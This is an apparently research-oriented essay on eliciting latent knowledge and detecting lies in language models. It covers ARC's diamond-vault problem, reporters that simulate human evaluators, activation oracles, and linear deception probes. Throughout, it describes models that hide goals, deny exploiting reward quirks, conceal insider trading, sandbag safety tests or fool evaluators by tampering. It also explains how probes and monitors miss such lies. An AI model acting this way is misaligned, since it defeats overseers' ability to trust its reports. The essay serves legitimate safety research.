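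This training might produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is and puts it into words. A human simulator looks only at the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person would believe on seeing them. People judge the training cases correctly, so the two reporters give identical answers there. In symbols, let $s_i$ be the predictor's activations in training case $i$, $h_i$ the human's answer and $r$ the reporter. Training looks for the reporter that minimizes

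$$L(r)=\sum_i \ell\big(r(s_i),h_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the reporter's answer is from the human's. If the predictor and the human are both right every time, then $h_i$ is the truth, the predictor's estimate and the human's belief all at once, and both reporters reach the minimum.

Labelling errors make the problem worse. If people mislabel 50 cases out of 10,000, a direct translator disagrees with 50 labels and a human simulator disagrees with none, so training favours the simulator. Suppose a stronger system then proposes something like plan B, but too complicated for people to see what happens to the camera. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe, so the search for good-looking plans again favours those that fool people.

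### What there is to translate

For most of its analysis, ARC assumes the predictor does explicit inference in a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. The human also has a Bayes net, with different variables, and direct translation means finding how the human's variables depend on the predictor's. For example, a person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond and reports the human description that fits.

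Direct translation is also possible, and may be easier, if the network represents the latent variable D (the diamond is there), because the reporter then only needs to decode D's value.

If the predictor is a direct mapping, like the camera-only network, a reporter has nothing to decode, but it will still learn to answer if trained. The early activations describe the plan, so the reporter could use the human labels on easy plans to learn its own shortcut from plans to answers about diamonds. It would then be making an inference that the predictor never made, and on hard plans it would have no advantage over any other classifier trained on the same labels. The reporter could instead become a human simulator, and the auditor would see a low training loss in either case.

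In that situation, "what the network knows" about the diamond has no definite content. Under plan B, everything inside the predictor is compatible with both "gone" and "safe", so neither answer misreports it.

ARC expected critics to object that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. It replied that the Bayes net is only one test case. Real predictors will probably do something similar some of the time, mixed with heuristics and methods nobody has thought of, and it would be odd for a training method to work on the mixture but fail on the simple case. If anything, ARC thought, messiness would make honest reporting harder. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that messy networks will escape the problem, but it assumes that a messy network still contains the relevant knowledge in some awkward format. A direct mapping may contain no knowledge of the diamond at all.

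An appendix to ARC's report addresses the difficulty more directly. It doesn't formally define knowledge, but it lists signs that together would make a strong case that a network knows a fact. One sign is that some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this lowers the network's loss. The camera-only network has no such feature for D. ARC could therefore say that this network doesn't know about the diamond, and that a reporter hasn't failed if it can't tell us about it.

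That position is consistent, but it limits what a solution to ELK would achieve. The system picks plans by their forecast outcomes, so it can pick a tampering plan without having any variable for tampering, in which case even a perfect translation method would give no warning.

ARC's intuition was that a network couldn't forecast the picture correctly after tampering unless it knew about the tampering. This is more plausible for a long video than for a single yes-or-no picture, where the vault numbers are a counterexample. In one of ARC's examples, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and much later the screen rips. To forecast what appears behind the rip, the predictor has to carry forward the information that the diamond is gone. The argument is weaker for tampering that never leaves a trace on any sensor, which unfortunately is the kind people would most need to ask the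 reporter about.

### Better labels and an impossibility theorem

ARC's first attempts to favour the direct translator relied on better training cases. A person who operates the vault by hand knows what they did to the camera, so they can correctly label tricks that would fool an onlooker. A reporter that simulates the onlooker gets these cases wrong. But a reporter could match the operator's labels using only human concepts, for example by checking for each of a hundred software flaws that a person might have exploited. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

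AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. But ARC worried that training a network may be a more efficient way to make discoveries than even automated science, so the predictor could stay ahead of what people understand. People might instead adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model may have no variable for a diamond. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing.

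In one of its illustrations, a network that understands viruses has to answer people who attribute flu to miasma, or bad air. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, "there was miasma" is roughly the right answer, because viruses cause the pattern that people use the word to explain. If somebody poisoned the guests, it is the wrong answer, even though people might see the same pattern. A translator therefore has to get the causes right, not just match words to appearances. ARC was most worried about networks whose concepts differ from human ones in ways that nobody could neatly describe.

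All these attempts change which answers earn a reward. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that rewards for answers can't guarantee an honest reporter on their own, even if every reward in training is correct. They describe the environment as a causal model $\mathcal M^*$ and the agent's beliefs as another causal model $\mathcal M^A$. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable $Y$ after it has observed $o$. The answer $y$ is truthful if $Y=y$ in the real environment. It is honest if $y$ is the value that the agent considers most likely:

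$$\Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y.$$

A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman and repeats one of his rare mistakes is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to identify the right answer. Developers who could always tell which answers were true could therefore encourage honesty in such an agent by rewarding true answers.

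In practice, developers can only reward answers that match the best guess of some evaluator, perhaps themselves. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a generalization of the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about agents that are robustly capable, which means that they act optimally under every possible change in the environment:

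- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that it has no preference among agents that are robustly capable on the training cases.

The first result holds because an agent that copies the mistakes earns more reward than one that doesn't. In the second, the evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best whether an agent's goal is to say what is true or to say what the evaluator would believe. A training method that selects only for capability therefore cannot exclude an agent with the latter goal. Outside training, the evaluator is sometimes wrong, and the two goals then call for different answers. ARC's point about equal loss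 has the same structure, and the theorem extends it from a human watching a video to any evaluator.

The second result shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Training might favour honest agents for some other reason, such as their simplicity, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has a subjective causal model with the same variables as the real environment, and that the developers share those variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions exclude ontology mismatch. They also exclude the direct mapping. If a network has no variable for D, $\Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(D\mid o)$ is undefined, and no answer about the diamond counts as honest or dishonest.

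Friedl and colleagues could reply that capable agents must have such a model, and they do draw on an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt that a robustly capable agent has learned the causal structure of its environment. But robust capability is a very demanding standard, and the camera-only network doesn't meet it, because it wouldn't correct its forecast if someone sealed the camera. Friedl and colleagues also allow the model to be implicit, as in the theorem about recovering a world model from an agent's choices, so even a robustly capable agent might have no internal stage for a reporter to read. Training a reporter on a direct mapping could still produce an evaluation simulator, but there would be no honest alternative for it to learn.

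### Penalizing reporters for how they work

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that depend on how a reporter arrives at its answers, and ARC had already tried several. One is to penalize complexity, which could favor a direct translator because it needs only a dictionary between two models, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. However, the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of people doesn't, so with a large enough predictor the human simulator is simpler.

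Another proposal is to penalize computing time. A human simulator has to infer everything from the video, while a direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. This advantage should be largest when the predictor represents the latent variable, because the translator then only has to read a single value. Under explicit inference, the translator may have to combine a huge number of variables ($10^{13}$ in one of ARC's examples). Under a direct mapping, the predictor has made no inference about the diamond, so the translator has nothing to reuse. ARC itself objected that simulating human inference on the training questions may take little computation. It thought this proposal more hopeful than most, and left open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions could make it work.

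ARC also considered penalizing reporters that read the predictor's late stages, because a human simulator depends on how the video turns out. But the predictor may compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to always show a diamond before deciding whether to steal it. A reporter that stops reading once it can predict what people will believe will answer "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the robber steals the diamond.

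The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals, which rewards a reporter for changing its answers when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the picture stays the same. A human simulator bases its answers only on the picture, so it can't earn this reward. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the picture would be 90% sure that the diamond is there. The reporter estimates this figure and uses the seed to answer "safe" nine times out of ten and "gone" otherwise. Its answers vary with the state, and the same state always gets the same answer, but they contain no information about the diamond. A reporter can do the same with a direct mapping, because the mapping's activations can differ between plans A and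 B even though both lead to 0.951.

Other entrants proposed having a second AI use the reporter's answers for some task, reasoning that random answers would not help it. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, or in what it says about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon.

Training can also make a reporter's answers true by changing what they refer to. In logic, a sentence is true only under an interpretation, which specifies what its names and predicates stand for, and any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation. Linking the word "diamond" to a pattern of activations gives the word an interpretation, and training selects whichever one fits the labels. Many patterns can fit by coincidence. With 4,000 activations, a weighted sum can typically reproduce any yes-or-no labels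 on 4,000 cases, even labels assigned by coin toss. More labels rule out these coincidences, but not a pattern that tracks what people believe about the diamond, because the labels come from those beliefs.

If the predictor has a variable for D, there is a correct interpretation to find, and the auditor can test a candidate interpretation with a causal intervention. If the predictor uses a direct mapping instead, any interpretation on which the network represents the diamond comes from the reporter.

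### Reading an answer that the model doesn't give

To measure whether a reporter works, researchers need a network that has knowledge it doesn't show, and they need to know what that knowledge is. They usually plant it themselves. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and makes a systematic mistake if it mentions Bob. In addition problems, for example, the mistake is to accept only totals whose first digit is one too high.

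Their reporter was a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. They trained it on prompts with Alice and tested it on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts, but not in Bob's, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe for either one therefore fits the training data, which makes this a small version of ARC's problem.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). They then asked how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's a probe recovers:

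$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}.$$

The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob and Alice. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

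A probe attached to the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but one attached to later layers sometimes tracked what the model was going to output. Performance on Alice's questions alone wouldn't have revealed this difference. A reporter attached near the end of a network may therefore report what the network is about to output.

These models were fairly easy to probe. They already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the extra training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so they may have learned Bob's mistakes as a small addition to a process that still computed the correct answers. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery on the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (leaving out the largest model, which was too expensive to retrain). That is still high, and it is good evidence that the models represent a latent variable that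 persists when the output is wrong.

### Is the reporter reading the network or the text?

A probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. It trains on about a million examples, and its tasks include answering questions about the instructions a model has received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and guessing which words come before or after a given stretch of activations.

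An oracle of this kind could behave like the human simulator by using the activations to reconstruct the text that the other model was reading, then answering from that text as any reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, along with their tendency to give vague or invented answers. A fair test needs questions that a reader couldn't answer from the text alone.

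Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three families of models that keep secrets, and Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on them. Twenty of the models play a game like Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52%. It had never seen activations from the secret-keeping models in training, so it must have got the extra information from the activations. Cywiński and colleagues had found that the most effective approach was often to write the beginning of a confession and let the model complete it. This approach doesn't need access to activations, and it still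 beat the oracle on one of the three families.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. With open-weight models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time.

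The open-weight figure may be poor because there was little in the activations for the oracle to find. The models being read answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. One would expect this from a shortcut that leads from a name and the word "food" to "pizza", with no stage that represents what the person likes.

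The oracle's training doesn't teach it to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong. When it answers wrongly or doesn't mention a concept, the information could be absent, or the oracle could be unable to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes these two possibilities and studies oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle doesn't mention tampering, an auditor therefore has only weak evidence that the network has no variable for it.

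*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate reader with a second persona that reviews the model's own answers. The persona is a set of added weights that stay off while the model answers a user. The auditor then switches them on and inserts a line that calls for an honest review. Dietz and colleagues recognized that if the training reviews contained only what an outside reader could see, the model would learn to imitate an outside reader. They therefore had another AI write the reviews after showing it how the model had answered the same request under both neutral and biased instructions.

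They tested the persona on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk, for example, was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. The persona had to say whether an answer exploited a quirk:

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered model itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
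| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Second persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Second persona, added weights off until the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Ordinary Llama had never learned the invented quirks, so it had to rely on what looked odd in the text. The persona did much better and often named the quirk correctly, which shows that it drew on knowledge from the altered model. It is less clear that the persona reported what went on while the model was writing. It might have remembered that population figures earn rewards and then noticed one in the answer. In the best version, the added weights were also on while the model reread its answer, so the activations differed slightly from the original ones. Leaving those weights off until the review began lowered the average to 84.8%.

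Dietz and colleagues tried to separate the two sources of accuracy in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They swapped the instructions attached to the answers, so that biased instructions appeared with unbiased answers and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for a persona trained and tested on Gemma's own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on answers from a different model, whose original reasoning Gemma had no access to. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's access to its own reasoning. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough, but it suggests that even a persona designed for introspection gets much of its accuracy from the visible text.

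The persona was very bad at detecting one kind of misbehaviour, making up statistics, unless its training covered it. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. If so, the persona had no knowledge of the falsehood to report. A direct mapping from the start of a sentence to a plausible percentage would produce this result.

### Knowledge that nobody planted

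Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, because researchers typically add a few well-defined facts or habits with brief training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies a more natural case, Chinese language models whose developers train them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. These models sometimes answer correctly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, which indicates that they learned the facts in ordinary training and later learned to suppress them.

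The test had 90 questions covering over 1,500 facts. Casademunt and colleagues put each question to a model ten times, and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. They recovered 26% of the facts from the smaller of their two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, by default, and 73% after further training on examples of honest behaviour. None of those examples concerned the censored topics, so they can't have taught the model the missing facts. Two methods that only change the prompt also worked well on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though no method removed every falsehood.

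Further training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, and so did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations, so not all of the improvement should be called honesty. These methods may mainly disrupt a habit of suppressing the truth. That still helps an auditor, but only if the rest of the network produces the truth once the habit is gone.

Casademunt and colleagues also had the censored models judge their own answers. A censored model detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored one when its answers were presented as another model's work. But when the smaller model was asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Direct questioning thus failed to elicit information that was available in the model.

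This is the best evidence so far that methods for drawing out hidden knowledge can work on knowledge a model gained in ordinary training, but the sample was favourable. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, so they already had behavioural evidence that the models knew the answers. The facts also have standard descriptions in human language, and the researchers could check them with an uncensored model. In ARC's problem, nobody can check whether the diamond is there, and the network's concepts may not match any human description.

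The experiments with planted knowledge have a similar limitation. They show that a reporter can often recover part of what a network has learned but leaves out of its outputs. They can't show how often ordinary training gives a network a variable for a fact like D, because the researchers planted the knowledge themselves. Few of the experiments test what a reporter outputs when there is nothing to find.

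Researchers could run that test in the vault example by training one predictor on the camera alone and another on both the camera and the scale under the diamond. They would then give both predictors the same kind of reporter and the same labels on easy plans. They would know the truth about the hard plans but keep it out of training. If both reporters did equally well on the hard plans, the labels would explain their success, whatever the predictors contained. If only the second reporter did well, it would probably be using something its predictor had learned about the diamond. If the first reporter were also as confident in its wrong answers as the second was in its right ones, auditors could not treat a reporter's confidence as evidence that the network has learned the answer.

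## Fitting a lie detector to activations

The simplest kind of reporter detects only whether the network is lying. Researchers usually count a statement as a lie if the model makes it while believing it to be false, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Their standard detector is a linear probe. It takes very little compute, because it reuses activations the model already computes, and it might detect a lie that can't be detected from the text. Building a probe takes only a few steps, but each assumes something about where and how the network represents the truth.

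### From labelled examples to a score

The auditor first needs examples of honest and deceptive responses. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely copied way to produce them, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on. The experimenters take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert it as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement is the same both times, the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction. This method assumes that a model lying for its own reasons will be in much the same internal state as a model following an instruction to lie.

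Next, the auditor chooses a layer. Reading a single layer assumes that the network has worked out the relevant fact by that layer and still holds it in a readable form. The best depth seems to vary with the kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter language model. The deeper probe was better at detecting lies the model told about itself, such as claiming to be human (an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.76), but much worse at detecting deliberately wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics (0.31 against 0.64).

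The network also produces a separate set of activations for every token, roughly every word, so the auditor has to decide which tokens to use. Some of the eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) read only the last token of a statement, which assumes that the network has judged the finished sentence by then. Others use every token except the last five. That leaves out the point where the sentence says "largest" or "smallest", so the probe can't simply learn which statements are true, but it assumes that the network intends to deceive throughout the statement. A third option is to add a follow-up question, such as "Did you lie?", and read the activations there. The network can then compute again whether its answer was true, which could matter if it does explicit inference and didn't need to compute the truth while it was lying.

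The auditor can then fit the probe. Write $h$ for the activations at the chosen layer, averaged over the chosen tokens, and let $y=1$ for a deceptive response and $y=0$ for an honest one. Logistic regression models the probability of deception as

$$P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimize

$$-\sum_i\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

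where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$ and the last term discourages large weights. The formula treats deception as a single direction in the space of activations. Moving a given distance along $w$ always adds the same amount to the log-odds of a lie, whether the lie is about whales or about the model's own goals. The training sets are also small. Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 statements at a time, few enough for many directions to fit them by coincidence.

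Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B to see which choices matter most. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. They compared only three layers, which may be why depth mattered less than it did for Moustafa and colleagues. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. A less encouraging reading is that a probe learns whatever distinguishes the two instructions, which includes more than intent.

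Finally, the auditor needs a threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor scores many honest responses and sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. These responses are usually a model's answers to ordinary instructions. Using them assumes that honest answers in other settings will get similar scores.

It is easy to set the threshold incorrectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%. The probe's AUROCs, which were above 0.96 in several of the tests, don't depend on the threshold.

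### A high AUROC and few catches

The gap between how well a probe ranks runs and how many deceptive ones it catches can be much larger than that. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or sorting an inbox, and put them under pressure, for example by corrupting a file they needed. A separate model then compared each agent's report to the user with the record of what the agent had done. One of the probes that Zhang and colleagues trained detects falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. On runs by Google's Gemini models, it had an AUROC of 0.979. But when they set the threshold so that 1% of neutral turns would raise a false alarm, it caught only seven of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all 37.

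These figures are compatible because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold. An AUROC of 0.979 means that, on average, about 2% of honest runs score higher than a deceptive run. A threshold that only the top 1% of honest runs exceed can therefore miss most of the lies.

Thirty-seven runs is a small sample. Zhang and colleagues also counted catches per run but false alarms per turn. A run lasted 16 turns on average, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than 1%. The probe read the activations of an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's transcripts. Whatever the probe detected could be inferred from the transcripts, so it can't have been a belief represented only in Gemini's activations.

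A low false-alarm rate matters so much because lies are probably rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 10 are lies, and a detector catches 19% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses. (These rates are illustrative and both apply to single responses, unlike those in AgentDecept.) The expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 1.9 | 8.1 | 10 |
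| Honest responses | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

The auditor has about 102 flagged responses to read, and about two of them are lies. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of responses are lies, and the detector catches a fraction $t$ of lies and flags a fraction $f$ of honest responses, then

$$P(\text{lie}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Here, 1.9% of flags are correct. Catching every lie would raise that only to 9%, because the 100 false alarms would remain. For half of the flags to be correct while the detector still catches 19% of lies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 5,300 honest responses.

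Such a detector can still save a lot of work. Lies are 19 times as common among the flagged responses as among all responses, so developers can use a probe to choose which responses get a slower and more expensive check. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) says that developers mostly use probes this way. But in the example, eight of the ten lies never get the slower check because the probe doesn't flag them.

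An auditor has a better chance of telling whether a model lies systematically about one topic. In 100 responses on that topic, the detector would flag about 19 from a lying model and about one from an honest model, provided false alarms don't cluster on that topic.

### What could a probe add to the outputs?

The reason to probe a network is that it may contain information its answers don't show. If the network only maps inputs directly to answers, what more could a probe find?

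In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one edit that made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its answers didn't distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, but a linear probe on its activations did, with an AUROC of 0.964.

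Before crediting the model with hidden knowledge, Villuri and colleagues looked at how it chose between the two words. In the final layer, with activations $h_L$, the model computes a margin

$$m=u^{\top}h_L,$$

where $u$ is the difference between the output weights for "yes" and "no". It answers "yes" if $m$ is positive. The margin was positive in all 1,200 cases, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions, and on its own it had an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the "hidden" knowledge was therefore already in the output probabilities. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off away from zero, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, with no access to the inner layers. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added almost nothing.

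A model's answers can be uninformative for three reasons. The answers may be miscalibrated, in which case the margin is informative but the cut-off is in the wrong place. The model's knowledge may be concealed, in which case a probe detects it but the margin doesn't show it. Or the knowledge may be absent, in which case both the margin and the probe fail.

A direct mapping can look like concealed knowledge. A probe on the camera-only vault network, like any other reporter, could learn its own shortcut from the description of the plan to the diamond. The probe would easily outperform the network's output, which is the same under both plans, even though the network would have no knowledge to conceal.

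When a direct mapping produces a false sentence, a probe can find features of the prompt and signs of how close the network came to giving a different answer. Both are available without a probe, the first from the prompt and the second from the output probabilities. An auditor who suspects a hidden belief should therefore compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text and with the output probabilities.

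Villuri and colleagues ran several comparisons of this kind. A classifier using a general-purpose text encoder scored only 0.642 on the logic task. But a probe on the model's activations still scored 0.817 when the experimenters removed the premises, which means that much of its success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. Comparing layers is more informative. The probe scored at most 0.60 in the first few layers and about 0.95 by layer 16, which suggests that the network did some of the computation for the task in between.

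In another test, the model had to check where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, although the prompt contained everything needed to find the answer. This is reassuring about linear probes because it shows that they can't always do the inference themselves. But when models wrote their own conclusions instead of judging given ones, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

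*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that activations contain information the text lacks. Two specially trained models denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, and their transcripts had the same structure once the experimenters removed the reasoning. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Someone reading the denials could not do that without knowing which model had produced them.

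Even here, the output probabilities may be enough. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probability of the reply that admits a lie with that of the reply that denies one. Across eight models with hidden goals, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for a probe that reads many layers and tokens at once. The output probabilities already contained the information, so the auditor could get it by asking the right question and looking at them instead of the reply. This method may stop working, because training that punishes admissions directly changes those probabilities.

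### When the kind of lie changes

An auditor will rarely have examples of the lies that matter most, so a probe trained on one kind of lie has to work on others. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test whether lie detectors generalize in this way. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. They count a statement as a model's belief if the model consistently asserts it when it has no reason to lie.

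Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compare the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which reads layer 20, with a probe that they trained by the same recipe at layer 40, the middle of the network. Both learned from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Their AUROCs on six of the datasets were:

| Kind of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, to win a game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
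| Falsehoods it has instructions to tell | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Neither layer works for every kind of lie, and moving the probe to rescue one dataset ruins another. (A score below 0.5 means that the probe ranks honest answers above lies.)

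The 0.94 in the last row is also less impressive than it looks. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, that probe flagged none of the 139 lies. Nearly all of these lies are denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that consisted of the same single sentence, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, only a little above the 0.733 that one in 40 random directions exceeded on the same replies.

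Setting a separate threshold for each dataset didn't solve the problem. Al Zami and colleagues evaluated six detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, and none caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve transfer by changing the training instructions. On ten datasets, Gemma 2 9B's default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement they could choose in advance reached 0.721. They also trained a set of probes aimed at different types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best of these for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, which is therefore an upper bound. In a separate test on artificial data, where they knew the type of deception beforehand, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored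 at least 0.993 on nine out of ten.

That last figure shows that the activations contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers within a dataset. It doesn't show that the network represents the truth, because the prompts that lead to lies may differ from the others in many ways, and the activations reflect those differences too.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated why a probe can fail to transfer to new datasets. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's lies in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, where it scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then broke the training activations down into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Restricting the probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen components raised the two lower scores to about 0.93 and 0.83,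 close to what probes trained on the new datasets achieved. They used labelled examples from the new datasets only to choose the components; the probe's weights still came from the role-playing data.

So the original probe had learned a poor direction even though better ones were available. Mahadik and Skapars reach a similar conclusion by restricting the directions a probe can use. They had two small Llama models play honest and deceptive characters, found the few directions that best separated the characters, and trained probes on those directions alone. These probes usually transferred better than probes trained on the full activations.

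How to interpret poor transfer depends on how the network encodes truth. Suppose it has a represented latent variable for whether its current statement is false, and later layers use this variable in every kind of lie. A probe that found the variable would transfer, so poor transfer would mean that the probe had learned something else, such as the tone of an instruction. Yoo and Skapars's result fits this case well, but it would also fit a network with several such variables, one for each kind of lie, if their directions overlapped.

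Under explicit inference, the network might compute the truth at different layers for different questions, or only when something depends on it. A probe fixed to one layer and one set of tokens would then detect some lies and miss others, much as in the table. Follow-up questions should help because they make the truth relevant again, but Moustafa and colleagues found that a probe trained on such a question transferred no better than their other probes.

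If the network instead uses a direct mapping for each kind of lie, a probe has no shared variable to find. A probe trained on one dataset could still score nearly perfectly on that dataset by using features of its prompts. It would transfer poorly to other datasets, except those with similar prompts, however carefully the auditor chose the direction. We should therefore expect high scores within a dataset and low scores between datasets whether the network uses direct mappings or represents a variable that the probe has missed.

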